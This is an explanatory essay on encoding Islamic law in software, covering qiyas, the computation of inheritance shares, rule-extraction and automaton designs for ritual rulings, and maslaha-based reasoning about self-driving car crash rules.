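# Encoding Islamic law and religious ethics in machine decisions: self-driving cars, halal automation and the question of whose values

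## What does it mean to encode Islamic law in a machine?

Encoding Islamic law in a machine means giving a computer a procedure that takes the facts of a case and returns the ruling Islamic law attaches to them, or picks an action that complies with it. The output may be advice, as when an app reports whether a user's ablution, the washing before prayer, was valid. It may also be a physical act, as when a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision brakes or swerves, or a slaughterhouse line cuts a chicken's throat. Jurists, philosophers and computer scientists have been publishing proposals for such procedures for more than a decade. In 2019 Dubai's government launched a "Virtual Ifta" service, designed in its pilot phase to answer about two hundred questions on prayer.

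### Sharia, fiqh and the sources

Muslims understand sharia as God's law. Fiqh, literally "deep understanding", is the human effort to discover what that law requires, together with the rulings jurists have reached so far. The Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, warns against picturing Islamic law as a collection of ready-made laws in scripture. A few rulings, such as the duty to pray five times a day, can be taken straight from the texts, but jurists reach many others by reasoning from them. A programmer who tries to encode sharia will therefore mostly be encoding fiqh, and has to say whose rulings the program follows.

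Sunni jurists work from four main sources. The Quran comes first, followed by the Sunna, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, recorded in reports called hadith. After these come consensus (ijma') and qiyas, the extension of a known ruling to a new case that shares its legal cause. Qiyas won acceptance slowly. Ahmad ibn Hanbal and other ninth-century traditionalists condemned it, the Zahiri school rejected it outright, and Twelver Shia jurists used the intellect ('aql) instead.

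Ijtihad is the reasoning a qualified jurist uses to reach a ruling when the texts do not settle a matter. In his widely used textbook *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, Kamali describes ijtihad as a collective duty of the Muslim community and its scholars, and says a sincere attempt deserves reward even if the result is mistaken.

Most rulings sort an act into one of five grades: obligatory (wajib), recommended (mandub), neutral (mubah), disapproved (makruh) or forbidden (haram). The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun defined fiqh by these grades, and *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem* (Abdelwahab, Daghbouche and Shannan, 2014) starts from his definition. A program that could answer only "allowed" or "forbidden" would lose the recommended and disapproved grades, which cover a good deal of religious life. The grades apply to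 the acts of a mukallaf, a person of age and of sound mind who is accountable before God.

### Causes, conditions and preventers

Other rulings tie these grades to facts. Arriqaaq's *Hukm al Wadi*, an introduction to this part of the theory, uses the example of zakat, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth. Owning at least a minimum amount is the cause of the duty. Having kept that wealth for a year is a condition. Debt is a preventer: where it is present, the duty does not arise even though everything else is in place. Written out, the ruling looks like this:

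`zakat is due IF wealth ≥ minimum AND held for one year AND NOT in debt`

That is already close to a line of code, and people who build rule-based systems rely on the resemblance.

A program that applies Islamic law must account for when an event happened as well as whether it did. Abdelwahab and colleagues distinguish what prevents an act from what nullifies it. Urinating before prayer breaks the state of ablution, so the person may not begin, while urinating during prayer voids the prayer. Their second example is marriage, where a difference of religion can bar a wedding or, if it arises later, dissolve the marriage after a waiting period.

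### One analogy, step by step

Wine is the textbook case of qiyas, or reasoning by analogy. The Quran (5:90) tells believers to avoid wine but does not mention narcotic drugs. In *A critical arguments of zahiris arguments against the methodology of Qiyas*, Habib lays out the four parts of the argument that extends the prohibition to them: an original case (wine), a new case (narcotic drugs), a legal cause ('illa) that they share (intoxication) and a ruling (prohibition).

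1. Find a case that the texts settle. Wine is forbidden.
2. Check that the texts do not already settle the new case.
3. Identify the feature of wine on which the prohibition depends.
4. Check whether the drug has that feature.
5. If it does, carry the prohibition over to the drug.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the third step. Kamali writes that when a text names the cause, jurists have no room to disagree about it. Wine has such a text, a hadith that says every intoxicant counts as wine. But some jurists never received that report, and others may have judged it unsound. *Irsyad Usul al-Fiqh 15*, a lesson published by the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, a Malaysian state body, describes how they could identify the cause without it, using a method of elimination called al-sabr wa al-taqsim. The jurist lists the features that might explain the prohibition: wine comes from grapes, it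 is liquid, it intoxicates, and it is impure. The jurist then rules out the ones that do not fit, which leaves intoxication. Being liquid, for instance, cannot be the cause, since water is liquid and lawful.

Jurists who use elimination do not always arrive at the same cause. The same lesson includes the example of a father's power, in classical law, to marry off a young virgin daughter without her permission. Hanafi jurists hold that the cause of this power is her youth, and Shafi'i jurists hold that it is her virginity. The choice matters for an adult woman who has never married, because the Shafi'i cause gives her father this power and the Hanafi cause does not. A computer could apply either cause without error, but it could not determine which is right.

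Abdelwahab and colleagues accept this limit. They say a machine could carry out the deductive part of qiyas completely, because deduction depends only on the form of the statements. Debate continues over whether a jurist has drawn the premises correctly from the religious texts. They also require the cause to be both necessary and sufficient for the ruling. Where a text states the cause, some jurists who reject qiyas can still reach the same answer on narcotics by syllogism: all intoxicants are forbidden, narcotics are intoxicants, so narcotics are forbidden. Once a person has determined the cause, a computer performs the same operation for both arguments.

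### Schools, fatwas and courts

A school (madhhab) is a tradition of jurisprudence with its own methods and rulings. The four large Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and the main Shia school is the Twelver or Ja'fari. They differ because their jurists accept different hadith, read the same word differently or identify different causes for a ruling. For example, the Hanafi school has read khamr, the Quranic word for wine, as the name of certain drinks only. The schools also differ on everyday matters such as ablution. In *Al-Ghasali*, which describes a rule-based system of the same name, Abdelwahab (2026) notes that Shafi'i jurists require the worshipper to wash the parts of the body in a set order, while Hanafi jurists treat the order as non-binding.

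The four Sunni schools nevertheless accept one another's rulings as legitimate, partly because of the attitude to honest error that Kamali describes. Kamali also recounts that legal theory developed mostly through the work of individual jurists acting privately, outside government, so no legislature chose one school over the others. Software has to handle the differences between the schools. Its designers can ask users which school they follow or choose one for them, perhaps without telling them.

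Most people encounter fiqh through a fatwa, a jurist's opinion on a question someone has asked. This jurist is a mufti among Sunnis and, for Twelver Shia, a senior scholar whom believers choose to follow. Moosapour, Mashayekhi and colleagues explain in *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse* (2018) that a fatwa has no legal force, although a follower feels an inner obligation to act on it. A court judgment, by contrast, binds the parties whether or not they agree, and the state can enforce it.

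Fatwas can still change the law. In 1999 Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, issued one that permitted some fertility treatments, including the use of donated embryos. Medical practice followed, and parliament later passed an act on embryo donation. A chatbot that answers religious questions functions like a mufti, though it may lack a mufti's authority. A crash rule, the instruction a self-driving car follows when it can no longer avoid a collision, doesn't fit the model of a mufti's opinion or a judge's ruling well, because it takes effect at once on people who neither asked for an opinion nor had a hearing.

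### Three ways to build the procedure

The proposals differ mainly in where the jurist's work enters.

With executable rules, a person supplies the relevant concepts and the rules that connect them, and the machine matches the facts of a case to the rules and deduces the ruling. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)*, describes the most ambitious version, a formal language that extends from the grammar of classical Arabic to legal deduction. Software can also help find the rules, but with the method he uses, someone must first supply a ruling for every combination of features before the program can work out which features matter. The four candidate features of wine would require 16 rulings (2⁴), and each further yes-or-no feature would double the number.

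In weighing by purposes, a person gives the machine a list of the goods that the law protects (classically religion, life, intellect, lineage and property) and some way of ranking them, and the machine selects the option that serves those goods best. This procedure is based on the jurisprudence of balancing, a human method that AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, want scholars to use when they assess AI. It covers choices between two benefits, choices between two harms, and cases that involve both benefit and harm. For the last kind, their model is another Quranic verse about wine and gambling, which says that they have some benefit but that the sin in them is greater.

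AbuTaleb and colleagues add that balancing does not apply where an act is clearly forbidden, so the benefits and harms of drinking wine, for example, may not be weighed again. They also tell non-specialists not to draw conclusions from the framework on their own, which is a problem for an engineer who hopes to automate it. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, come closer to a machine procedure. They assess crash rules by maslaha, the benefit that the law recognises. Some jurists read maslaha as welfare to be increased, and others as duty fixed by revelation.

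To train a model, people supply texts and usually also examples or corrections that show what a good answer looks like. The model learns statistical patterns from these and uses them to answer new questions, without anyone writing down the rule. It may correctly answer that narcotics are forbidden, but neither its makers nor its users can point to the step where it identified intoxication as the cause of the prohibition. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, treat this opacity as a religious problem as well as a technical one because they hold that justice ('adl) requires transparency.

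Designers also mix the methods. In Abdelwahab's *Al-Ghasali*, the rules alone produce the verdict, and a language model puts it into readable sentences. *ArGen* (2025), which draws on Hindu thought among other traditions, combines model training with policies written as code.

### Who proposes this, and why

Abdelwahab and colleagues, two of them at an association in Hanover and one at the sharia faculty of Umm al-Qura University in Mecca, want to make Islamic law more predictable. They hope to replace ad hoc reasoning with arguments that others can test, so that people in the same position receive the same ruling and can see why. They cite al-Khwarizmi, whose name gave us the word "algorithm", as a precedent. By their account, the most important part of his ninth-century book on algebra deals with Islamic inheritance law. The precedent is relevant, but inheritance is about the easiest case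 they could choose. Its answers are shares of an estate, and al-Khwarizmi could reduce each problem to a linear equation, which is possible for few questions about a car crash.

AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, worry more about timing. They argue that Islamic scholars were slow to respond to social media and gave most of their guidance after habits had formed. This time they want jurists to judge the purpose and design of the technology from the outset.

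The most common motive is the complaint that machine ethics relies too heavily on Western thought. Elmahjub and Qadir, a legal scholar and a computer scientist at Qatar University, find a "Eurocentric bias" in the debate over crash rules, even though self-driving cars will be used across many cultures and religions. They trace this bias to the West's economic and political dominance. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) makes the same criticism of AI ethics as a whole. Kannike and Fahm, who teach in Nigeria, object to ethical guidelines based on a single culture's philosophy. The complaint also comes from outside Islam. *ArGen* traces much of the early work on machine ethics to utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of consequences and of duties), and cites proposals that start instead from Hindu ideas of context-specific duty or from the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

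This seems a fair description of the field. Even governments in the Gulf have written AI principles with little Islamic content. Dubai's 2019 guidelines are written for a worldwide audience, and the Saudi principles of 2022 invoke cultural values but give little detail on what those values would change. It is harder to know how often an Islamic starting point would lead to a different decision. Elmahjub and Qadir themselves find two positions among the classical jurists on the preservation of life, one similar to deontology and the other to consequentialism.

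*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) traces the disagreement to a deeper question about what people can know at all. Islamic theology includes the unseen (ghayb), which the paper compares to the gap philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. If that is right, engineers cannot accommodate Islam just by adding another set of cultural preferences to an existing system.

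## Can Islamic rulings be written as rules a computer executes?

Some can, and programmers have already encoded the rules of inheritance, the most arithmetical part of fiqh. Three verses of the Quran's fourth chapter supply most of the fixed shares, and the facts a program needs (who died, who survives, what the estate is worth) are usually easy to establish. *MAWARITH* (2026), a collection of inheritance problems for testing language models, breaks each case into steps. The solver finds the relatives who qualify, removes those whom a closer relative blocks, assigns the fixed shares, and adjusts the shares if they do not add up to the whole estate.

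### One family, two programs

A woman dies and leaves a husband and two full sisters, but no children or living parents. The Quran gives the husband half (4:12) and the two sisters two-thirds between them (4:176). These shares exceed the whole estate, since 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6.

Sunni jurists reduce all the shares in the same proportion, a procedure called 'awl. Dividing each share by 7/6 gives the husband 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. Twelver Shia jurists reject 'awl. They pay the husband his half in full and give the sisters what remains, so the sisters bear the whole shortfall. On an estate of $42,000 the results are:

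| Heir | Share in the Quran | Sunni result | Twelver Shia result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1/2 | 3/7 ($18,000) | 1/2 ($21,000) |
| Each sister | 1/3 | 2/7 ($12,000) | 1/4 ($10,500) |

For this family, the two programs are identical until the last step:

```
1. subtract debts and bequests from the estate
2. husband = 1/2, sisters = 2/3
3. total = husband + sisters
4. if total > 1:
     Sunni:         divide both shares by total
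     Twelver Shia:  sisters = 1 - husband
```

For other families, the programs would diverge earlier. If a man dies leaving only a daughter and a full brother, Sunni law gives each of them half, while Twelver law gives the daughter everything because a child excludes the dead man's siblings from inheriting.

Abdelwahab (2026), in *A Model-Theoretic Formalization of Al-Khwārizmī's 'ilm al-farā'id*, traces the fourth step to a preposition. The Quran gives the husband half "of what" his wife leaves, but gives the sisters two-thirds "out of what" the dead person left. A strict reading, attributed to the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas, takes the husband's half from the whole estate and the sisters' two-thirds from a smaller base, p. The sisters' share, 2/3 × p, must equal the remaining half, so p is 3/4 of the estate, which gives the same result as Twelver law. The other reading, which Abdelwahab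 associates with the caliph Umar, treats the two phrases alike and scales both shares by the same factor, X. The shares must add up to the whole estate, so X/2 + 2X/3 = 1 and X is 6/7.

The second step also depends on an interpretation. Under one Quranic verse a brother or sister receives a sixth, and under another a lone sister receives half. Nearly all jurists conclude that the verses concern different relatives, and that the first means half-siblings on the mother's side. The historian David Powers assumed that both verses meant the same relatives and judged the text incoherent. Abdelwahab replies that the Arabic word for a sibling has three ordinary senses, which makes nine possible combinations across the two verses, and that a contradiction under one of them does not make the whole system inconsistent. This is logically right, but it means that jurists have to choose among the nine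 before anyone can write the second line of the program.

Once they have chosen, the arithmetic can go well beyond adding fractions. In one classical problem a man leaves two sons and wills to a stranger a third of his estate minus a quarter of what one son receives. The bequest depends on the son's share, and the son's share depends on the bequest. If the estate is 1, each son's share is x and the bequest is w, then:

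`2x + w = 1`
`w = 1/3 − x/4`

Each son receives 8/21 and the stranger 5/21, which is below the one-third limit that Islamic law sets on bequests. Abdelwahab proves that every case in the class he defines reduces to a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, and that a standard elimination procedure solves them exactly.

Shares can also add up to less than the whole estate. A mother and a daughter are due 1/6 and 1/2, which leaves a third over. Dividing the surplus in proportion to their shares, a procedure called radd, brings them to 1/4 and 3/4. The schools disagree about whether a widow or widower may take part in radd. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a coded inheritance calculator, which handles such disagreements by returning a separate distribution for each school. This works well for a program that only gives advice, but the family can divide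 the estate only once, so someone still has to pick a school.

### Fiqh as a decision problem

In *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence*, Abdelwahab and colleagues try to do for all of Islamic law what al-Khwarizmi did for inheritance. They take their framework from the mathematician David Hilbert, who in 1928 asked for a procedure that would determine whether any statement follows from a set of axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists for first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Some weaker logics do have one, and the paper proposes writing fiqh in one of those.

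The paper calls legislation "complete" if every question has a ruling, and "consistent" if every ruling has a reason. Its main result is that if jurists express fiqh in a system that is logically complete and decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure always ends with a yes or a no, then a machine can determine whether fiqh has both properties. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can express fiqh in such a system, and doing so would be nearly all the work.

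The second definition is also weaker than its name suggests. Logicians call a set of rules inconsistent if it yields both a statement and its negation. But a rulebook that classed the same ablution as valid for one reason and invalid for another would pass the paper's test, because both rulings have a reason. A programmer who merged the rules of two schools could easily produce such a rulebook.

Abdelwahab and colleagues worked on the Shafi'i rules of purification, especially tayammum, the dry ablution with clean earth that replaces washing when a person has no water or cannot use it. They described every question by four elements (who acts, with what, for what reason and how), listed the possible values of each, and had a computer generate the combinations. This produced about 15 billion possible questions for tayammum alone and about two trillion for the whole chapter on purification.

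They then excluded the combinations that made no sense and reduced the others by hand to short rules, such as the rule that tayammum becomes invalid when water becomes available. They presumably worked from patterns, since nobody can read 15 billion rows. They could find no underlying maxim in the Shafi'i books for several rules, including the one against purifying oneself with water that someone has already used. They suggest that if these gaps are confirmed, Shafi'i scholars would have to revisit their reasons for the rules. A Shafi'i scholar could answer that a rule may rest directly on a text and need no maxim.

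The paper also notes that applying a finished rule to a particular case takes few steps, while deducing new general rules from old ones is as hard as the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. Every known method for solving that problem can require a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Extracting conditions and causes from a table

Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Ṣabr wa al-Taqsim*, replaces the reduction by hand with an algorithm. He simplifies tayammum to five yes-or-no questions:

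- Is the person in a state of minor ritual impurity?
- Is water available?
- Does the person have a valid excuse for not using it?
- Has the time for the prayer begun?
- Is suitable earth available?

Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and a jurist enters a ruling for each. In the Shafi'i table that Abdelwahab prints, three of the 32 rows permit tayammum. The algorithm then searches for the shortest rules that reproduce the table.

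1. It tries every partial description, such as "no water" or "impure, and the prayer time has begun". If all the rows that fit the description have the same ruling, it keeps the description as a rule. Each feature can be present, absent or left out, so there are 3⁵ = 243 descriptions to try.
2. It deletes any rule that contains a shorter rule with the same ruling.
3. It compares the rules that permit tayammum. The features common to all of them are conditions, and the remaining features are candidate causes.
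4. It examines the rules that forbid tayammum. If the absence of a condition or cause does not account for one of them, the rule contains a preventer.

Two permitting rules survive, and together they read:

`tayammum is permitted IF impure AND prayer time begun AND earth available AND (no water OR excuse)`

The first three features are the conditions, and the last two are the candidate causes. The algorithm found no preventer in this table.

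The algorithm could not have found a preventer in any complete yes-or-no table. In the zakat rule, for example, debt is the preventer. A table of that rule's three features has eight rows, and zakat is due in only one, so the single permitting rule is "enough wealth, held for a year, no debt". When the fourth step reaches the rule that a person in debt owes nothing, the absence of "no debt" already accounts for it, so the algorithm classes debt as a missing condition. The same thing happens in larger tables, because any feature in a shortest forbidding rule has its opposite in at least one of the shortest permitting rules. The verdicts remain correct, but a table of verdicts does not record the distinction jurists make between a missing condition and a preventer.

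Abdelwahab acknowledges two other limits. When a table yields only one permitting rule, as it does for zakat, a jurist has to decide which feature is the cause. The algorithm also cannot test whether a candidate cause suits the purpose of the law. If someone adds an irrelevant feature to the table and assigns rulings that depend on it, the algorithm will report that feature as a candidate cause.

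A larger problem is that the algorithm needs all 32 rulings at the outset, so it can summarise a finished chapter of law but cannot extend one. A classical jurist, by contrast, uses elimination to get from a known ruling, such as the ban on wine, to an unknown one. The algorithm may be most promising as a way to compare schools. Jurists from two schools could each fill in a table, and a computer could list every row on which they differ.

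For larger chapters, Abdelwahab links small tables. The chapter on prayer needs only one answer from the chapter on purification, which is whether the person is pure. That answer and three further questions give the prayer table 16 rows, and a simplified pilgrimage table that builds on it has eight. The three tables have 56 rows in total, while a single table with all ten questions would have 1,024. Sometimes the higher chapter also depends on whether the person became pure with water or with earth, and then the lower chapter has to supply more than one answer.

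### Compiling the rules into an automaton

In *Al-Ghasali*, Abdelwahab turns the extracted rules into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and has no other memory. Each combination of answers is a state, so n yes-or-no questions produce 2ⁿ states. Before anyone uses the system, a program marks the states that satisfy the ruling. The user then presses buttons for events such as "time entered" or "water lost", and each press moves the automaton to another state. When the user presses the button for the main act, such as praying, the program checks whether the current state is marked.

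Ablution is difficult to model as an automaton because the Shafi'i school requires washing in a set order, and an automaton's state does not record how it was reached. Abdelwahab solves this by making the order a variable. His example has three variables: right arm washed, left arm washed, and order respected. The order variable starts at 1 and falls to 0 if the left arm is washed first.

| | Right arm first | Left arm first |
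|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| After the first arm | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After the second arm | (1, 1, 1): valid | (1, 1, 0): invalid |

Both worshippers have washed both arms, and only the third variable distinguishes them. The method works for longer sequences too, and a Hanafi version could omit the variable.

However, the example is wrong about Shafi'i law. The school requires the order face, arms, head, feet. Washing the right arm before the left is only recommended, so a person who washes the left arm first still performs a valid ablution. Al-Nawawi, the thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist whose manual the paper cites on the order of washing, treats washing the right arm first as a recommendation. Abdelwahab and colleagues also list the arms as one item in the obligatory steps for their own ablution program. The automaton in the example would therefore reject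 a valid ablution, although the error does not affect the paper's theorems.

The automaton also could not have returned the correct answer, "valid, but not the recommended way", because *Al-Ghasali* defines it with only two outcomes. The extraction algorithm can work with all five grades of ruling.

### What the language model adds

A language model then puts the verdict into words. To stop it from producing unsupported rulings or reasons, the program in Abdelwahab's design builds a small grammar from the automaton's record of the session and, at each step, sets the probability of every word outside that grammar to zero. In his example, the automaton has found a person's tayammum valid, with the lack of water as the cause and the presence of dust as a condition. The model cannot write "invalid" or give another cause, such as eating camel meat. It must also take its connecting words from a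 list that excludes "but", "however" and "not", so it cannot state the verdict and then undermine it.

This would work, mainly because the grammar printed in the paper permits only one filling for each slot. A template with blanks would produce the same sentence without a language model.

The software the paper describes does not appear to include the constraint. It puts the session's whole history into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model (GLM-4.6 in the author's test) through a web interface, and displays the reply. Abdelwahab calls the model in this role a virtual mufti. To block words, the program would need access to the model's probabilities at each step, or a provider that accepts a grammar along with the prompt. The paper mentions neither and reports no test of the constrained sentences, so the constrained version is best regarded as a specification.

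The paper defines a "decisional hallucination" as text from the model that states the wrong ruling. To prove that this cannot happen, it argues that the automaton's verdict stays correct whatever the model writes. This protects the verdict inside the program, but a user who reads only the model's explanation is not protected unless the grammar is actually running.

### From lookup tables to undecidable programs

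*Al-Ghasali* also ranks legal programs by how much computing they need. Propositional rules, such as those for tayammum, rank lowest and combine a fixed list of yes-or-no facts.

Kinship needs more. A rule that applies to all of a dead person's descendants has to define ancestry, and the definition refers to itself:

`x is an ancestor of y IF x is a parent of y`
`x is an ancestor of y IF x is a parent of z AND z is an ancestor of y`

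A family tree can have any number of generations, so no fixed list of yes-or-no questions covers every tree, and a programmer can no longer prepare all the answers in advance. Instead, the program applies the two rules repeatedly until no new ancestors appear. This always ends because a family has finitely many members, and the time it takes grows only polynomially with the amount of data. Computer scientists call the language of such rules Datalog.

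The most expressive programs have rules that can construct new objects without limit, making f(x) from x, then f(f(x)) from f(x), and so on. These programs can carry out any computation. The class is undecidable, which means no single procedure can determine for every program in it whether a given conclusion follows. Many programs in the class still finish and give correct answers.

Abdelwahab deliberately keeps his system at the bottom level, where a program always returns an answer quickly. This restriction rules out recursive kinship rules, which he says inheritance, guardianship and the forbidden degrees of marriage call for. The system therefore leaves out the general form of inheritance law, the best example of computable fiqh. His inheritance paper avoids the recursion by starting from a fixed list of classes of heirs, so someone has to work out beforehand how each survivor is related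 to the dead person.

### What the proofs cover

The main technical claim of *Al-Ghasali* is that the system gives its verdict in constant time. This is a weak result, because a lookup table can store any function with a finite list of yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The table would return randomly chosen verdicts just as fast as correct ones.

The effort goes into preparing the table. With 20 conditions it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. A jurist who ruled on one row a minute, eight hours every day, would need about six years. The extraction algorithm would then have to test some 3.5 billion partial descriptions, which is feasible for a computer. Abdelwahab expects a single chapter to have no more than about ten conditions, or 1,024 rows, which a jurist could finish in a little over two days. But in *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)*, Abdelwahab writes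 that sale and marriage may each involve dozens of interacting variables, with tables that grow exponentially. Dividing these chapters into sub-chapters helps only if the variables interact mostly within each part.

Jurists could avoid the labour by writing the rules directly and letting a computer fill in the table, and most probably would. But the extraction algorithm would then mostly return the rules the jurists had written, perhaps in shorter form.

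The proofs also assume that the facts are right. Abdelwahab says that logic determines the legal consequences of a situation, while evidence, sometimes from medicine or astronomy, establishes what the situation is. Even simple facts can require judgment. If the only water is for sale at an outrageous price, someone has to decide whether it counts as "available" before entering a 1 or a 0. This problem would arise constantly in a self-driving car. Its sensors might indicate a 70 per cent chance that a shape in the road is a person, and an engineer would have to choose the probability at which the program treats "person" as true.

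Language can introduce errors too. The larger system in *Theoretical Foundations* reads questions in classical Arabic with full vowel signs, which show who did what to whom. Most people type Arabic without them, so another program would have to add them. Abdelwahab warns that one wrong case ending could assign a person the wrong legal role and lead to an incorrect fatwa. The first phase of his future work is a proof of concept for this system, limited to a single small chapter such as tayammum. He describes a separate prototype that accepts ordinary Arabic and asks the user to confirm the language model's interpretation of the question before applying any rules.

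### Does a chapter of law ever close?

The method depends on what Abdelwahab calls a closed chapter, one in which a finite list of legally relevant concepts covers every future case. New objects can appear as long as the existing concepts can describe them. *Computational Extraction* presents closure as a condition and does not claim that every chapter meets it. If a single case requires a new concept, Abdelwahab writes, the assumption is false and jurists have to rebuild the table.

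*Al-Ghasali* goes further and argues that the chapters on ritual worship are permanently closed. Revelation fixes the forms of worship, so no future jurist can invent a new kind of prayer or fast. When something unprecedented appears, such as space travel or a synthetic material, jurists assign it to a category already in the texts.

This is plausible for the list of concepts, but applying them can still take fresh legal reasoning. An astronaut in low orbit, for example, sees a sunrise about every ninety minutes, so a jurist has to decide what "prayer time has begun" means in orbit before anyone can fill in that column of the table. The written chapter stays closed, but ijtihad is still needed when facts are coded as ones and zeros.

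The argument is much weaker for traffic, because it rests on the special status of worship, and no scripture lists which features of a car crash matter. These may include the number of people at risk, whether a pedestrian crossed against the light, or whether the manufacturer knew of a fault in the brakes. Jurists have only begun to discuss such cases, so they could not yet call the list complete. Several likely features, such as speed and the probability of death, are quantities, and describing each one even roughly would take several yes-or-no questions. Industrial slaughter is closer to worship because many of its conditions come from texts, although using a machine raises the new question of who counts as the slaughterer.

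An automaton also cannot detect when its chapter of law needs a concept that is not on its list. Its states represent only the listed concepts, so it assigns a case that depends on a new one to an existing state and returns a verdict as quickly as usual. A worshipper puzzled by an app can ask a scholar, but passengers in a car that is about to crash have no time to.

In *A Model-based Semantic Network for Smart Representation*, Mabrouk proposes storing Shafi'i rulings as a network in which each element of a ruling, such as a condition or a mandatory act, is a separate node. Jurists would supply the content, and engineers would spell out the assumptions that jurists usually leave unstated. Users could ask, for example, whether every act of worship requires an intention. For questions that match no stored ruling, a separate "fatwa engine" would apply legal maxims and the general principles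 of Islamic legislation. Jurists would keep updating the stored rulings in response to users' questions. Mabrouk leaves implementation details to later work. The fatwa engine would be the hardest part to build, because it would have to reason from principles that do not specify in advance which facts matter.

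## Can a machine decide by the purposes of the law instead of its rules?

A machine can decide by the purposes of the law, but only after people have made most of the decision for it. Jurists list the goods that the law protects and roughly rank them, and a program can store both the list and the ranking. But these don't determine how much property a town should give up to make a death slightly less likely, and people have to settle such questions before a program can apply the list. Jurists also disagree about whether anyone should weigh benefits against harms by adding them up at all.

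### Five purposes at three levels

The standard list of the law's purposes comes from Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, a jurist and theologian who died in 1111. In a passage translated in Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia*, he defines maslaha as "the protection of the objectives of the Sharia" and names religion, life, intellect, lineage and property as the five objectives. He counts whatever protects them as a benefit and whatever fails to protect them as a harm. Some scholars add honour as a sixth, as Auda (2025) does in *What are Maqāṣid al-Shariah?*, while Setia (2016), in *Freeing Maqāṣid and Maṣlaḥa from Surreptitious Utilitarianism*, suggests that honour can be placed under lineage.

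Jurists also sort benefits by how badly people need them. Necessities (darurat) are goods that social order depends on. Needs (hajiyyat) are goods whose absence causes hardship but not collapse, and refinements (tahsiniyyat) improve life once necessities and needs are met. Auda compares the scheme to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A single purpose, such as protecting life, can involve all three levels. Emergency surgery is a necessity, while pain relief afterwards might count as a need and a quiet hospital room as a refinement.

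The order of the five purposes is less settled than the list. *A Utilitarian Islamic Jurist* (2025) examines al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist from Granada who made maslaha the foundation of his legal theory. He put religion first and life second. Because life outranks property, a person in fear of death may steal. He left the order of intellect, lineage and property unclear, so a programmer who wanted a complete ranking would have to choose the order of those three.

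The purposes also changed how jurists reasoned by analogy. *The Ethical Turn in Legal Analogy* describes how eleventh-century jurists went from treating the legal cause as a sign that a ruling applies to seeing it as the ethical content of God's command. After al-Ghazali, a jurist could test a proposed cause by asking whether it brought about maslaha, a test that Abdelwahab's extraction algorithm cannot perform.

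### Two readings of maslaha

Jurists agree that God wills the good of humankind, but disagree about how people can know what is good and about what to do once they know it. In *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse*, Elmahjub (2021) finds a duty-based reading in al-Ghazali and his teacher al-Juwayni, and a welfare-based reading in three later jurists.

| Jurist | How people know what is good | How to choose |
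|---|---|---|
| al-Juwayni (d. 1085) | Revelation | Obey the texts and extend them only by analogy |
| al-Ghazali (d. 1111) | Revelation | Fulfil the duties that the texts express or imply |
| al-Razi (d. 1210) | Revelation, but also pleasure and pain | Do what brings more good than harm |
| Ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1261) | Reason, in worldly matters | Weigh degrees of good and harm |
| al-Shatibi (d. 1388) | Revelation | Weigh the consequences |

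Al-Shatibi agrees with al-Ghazali in the middle column and with al-Razi in the last. The middle column determines who may write the program's list of goods, and the last determines whether the program may add and subtract them.

Al-Ghazali's position would translate into prohibitions. He rejected torturing a suspected thief for information, and he would not let passengers on a sinking boat throw one person overboard to save the rest, whereas al-Shatibi would sacrifice one life for many. Al-Ghazali let jurists reason from the law's purposes where no text applied, but only when the good at stake belonged to the entire community. A traffic system that followed this condition would rarely weigh purposes, because its decisions seldom determine whether the Muslim community survives.

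Ibn Abd al-Salam comes closest to a formula. He matched the balance of good and harm in an act to the five grades of ruling, so that pure good makes the act obligatory, pure harm makes it forbidden, and mixtures fall in between. A programmer could turn this into a numerical scale, but would have to decide how much good makes an act obligatory rather than recommended.

Other scholars dispute these labels. Elmahjub cites Sari Nusseibeh, who describes al-Ghazali's theory as utilitarian, and Rami Koujah, who considers it duty-based. Andrew March calls maslaha the leading example of utilitarian reasoning, while Khaled Abou El Fadl objects that a general exception for utility would leave the sharia without absolute values. The utilitarian label needs qualifying even for al-Shatibi. *A Utilitarian Islamic Jurist* defends it because he judged acts by the general good, as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart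 Mill did. But Bentham and Mill thought anyone could recognise pleasure and pain, while al-Shatibi held that reason alone cannot identify what benefits people, because the most important benefits come in the afterlife, where no sensor can measure them.

Setia rejects the comparison with utilitarianism altogether. He follows the Syrian scholar al-Buti (1929–2013), who held that a worldly benefit is not a benefit if it leads to harm in the afterlife.

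Elmahjub's (2022) own solution, in *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care*, combines the two readings by putting the duty to preserve life first and consequences second. Euthanasia stays forbidden whatever the balance of pain and cost. Doctors may stop futile treatment, but they must first meet safeguards such as unanimous agreement among the medical team and a waiting period. They may weigh suffering, the prospects of recovery and expense only after meeting these safeguards.

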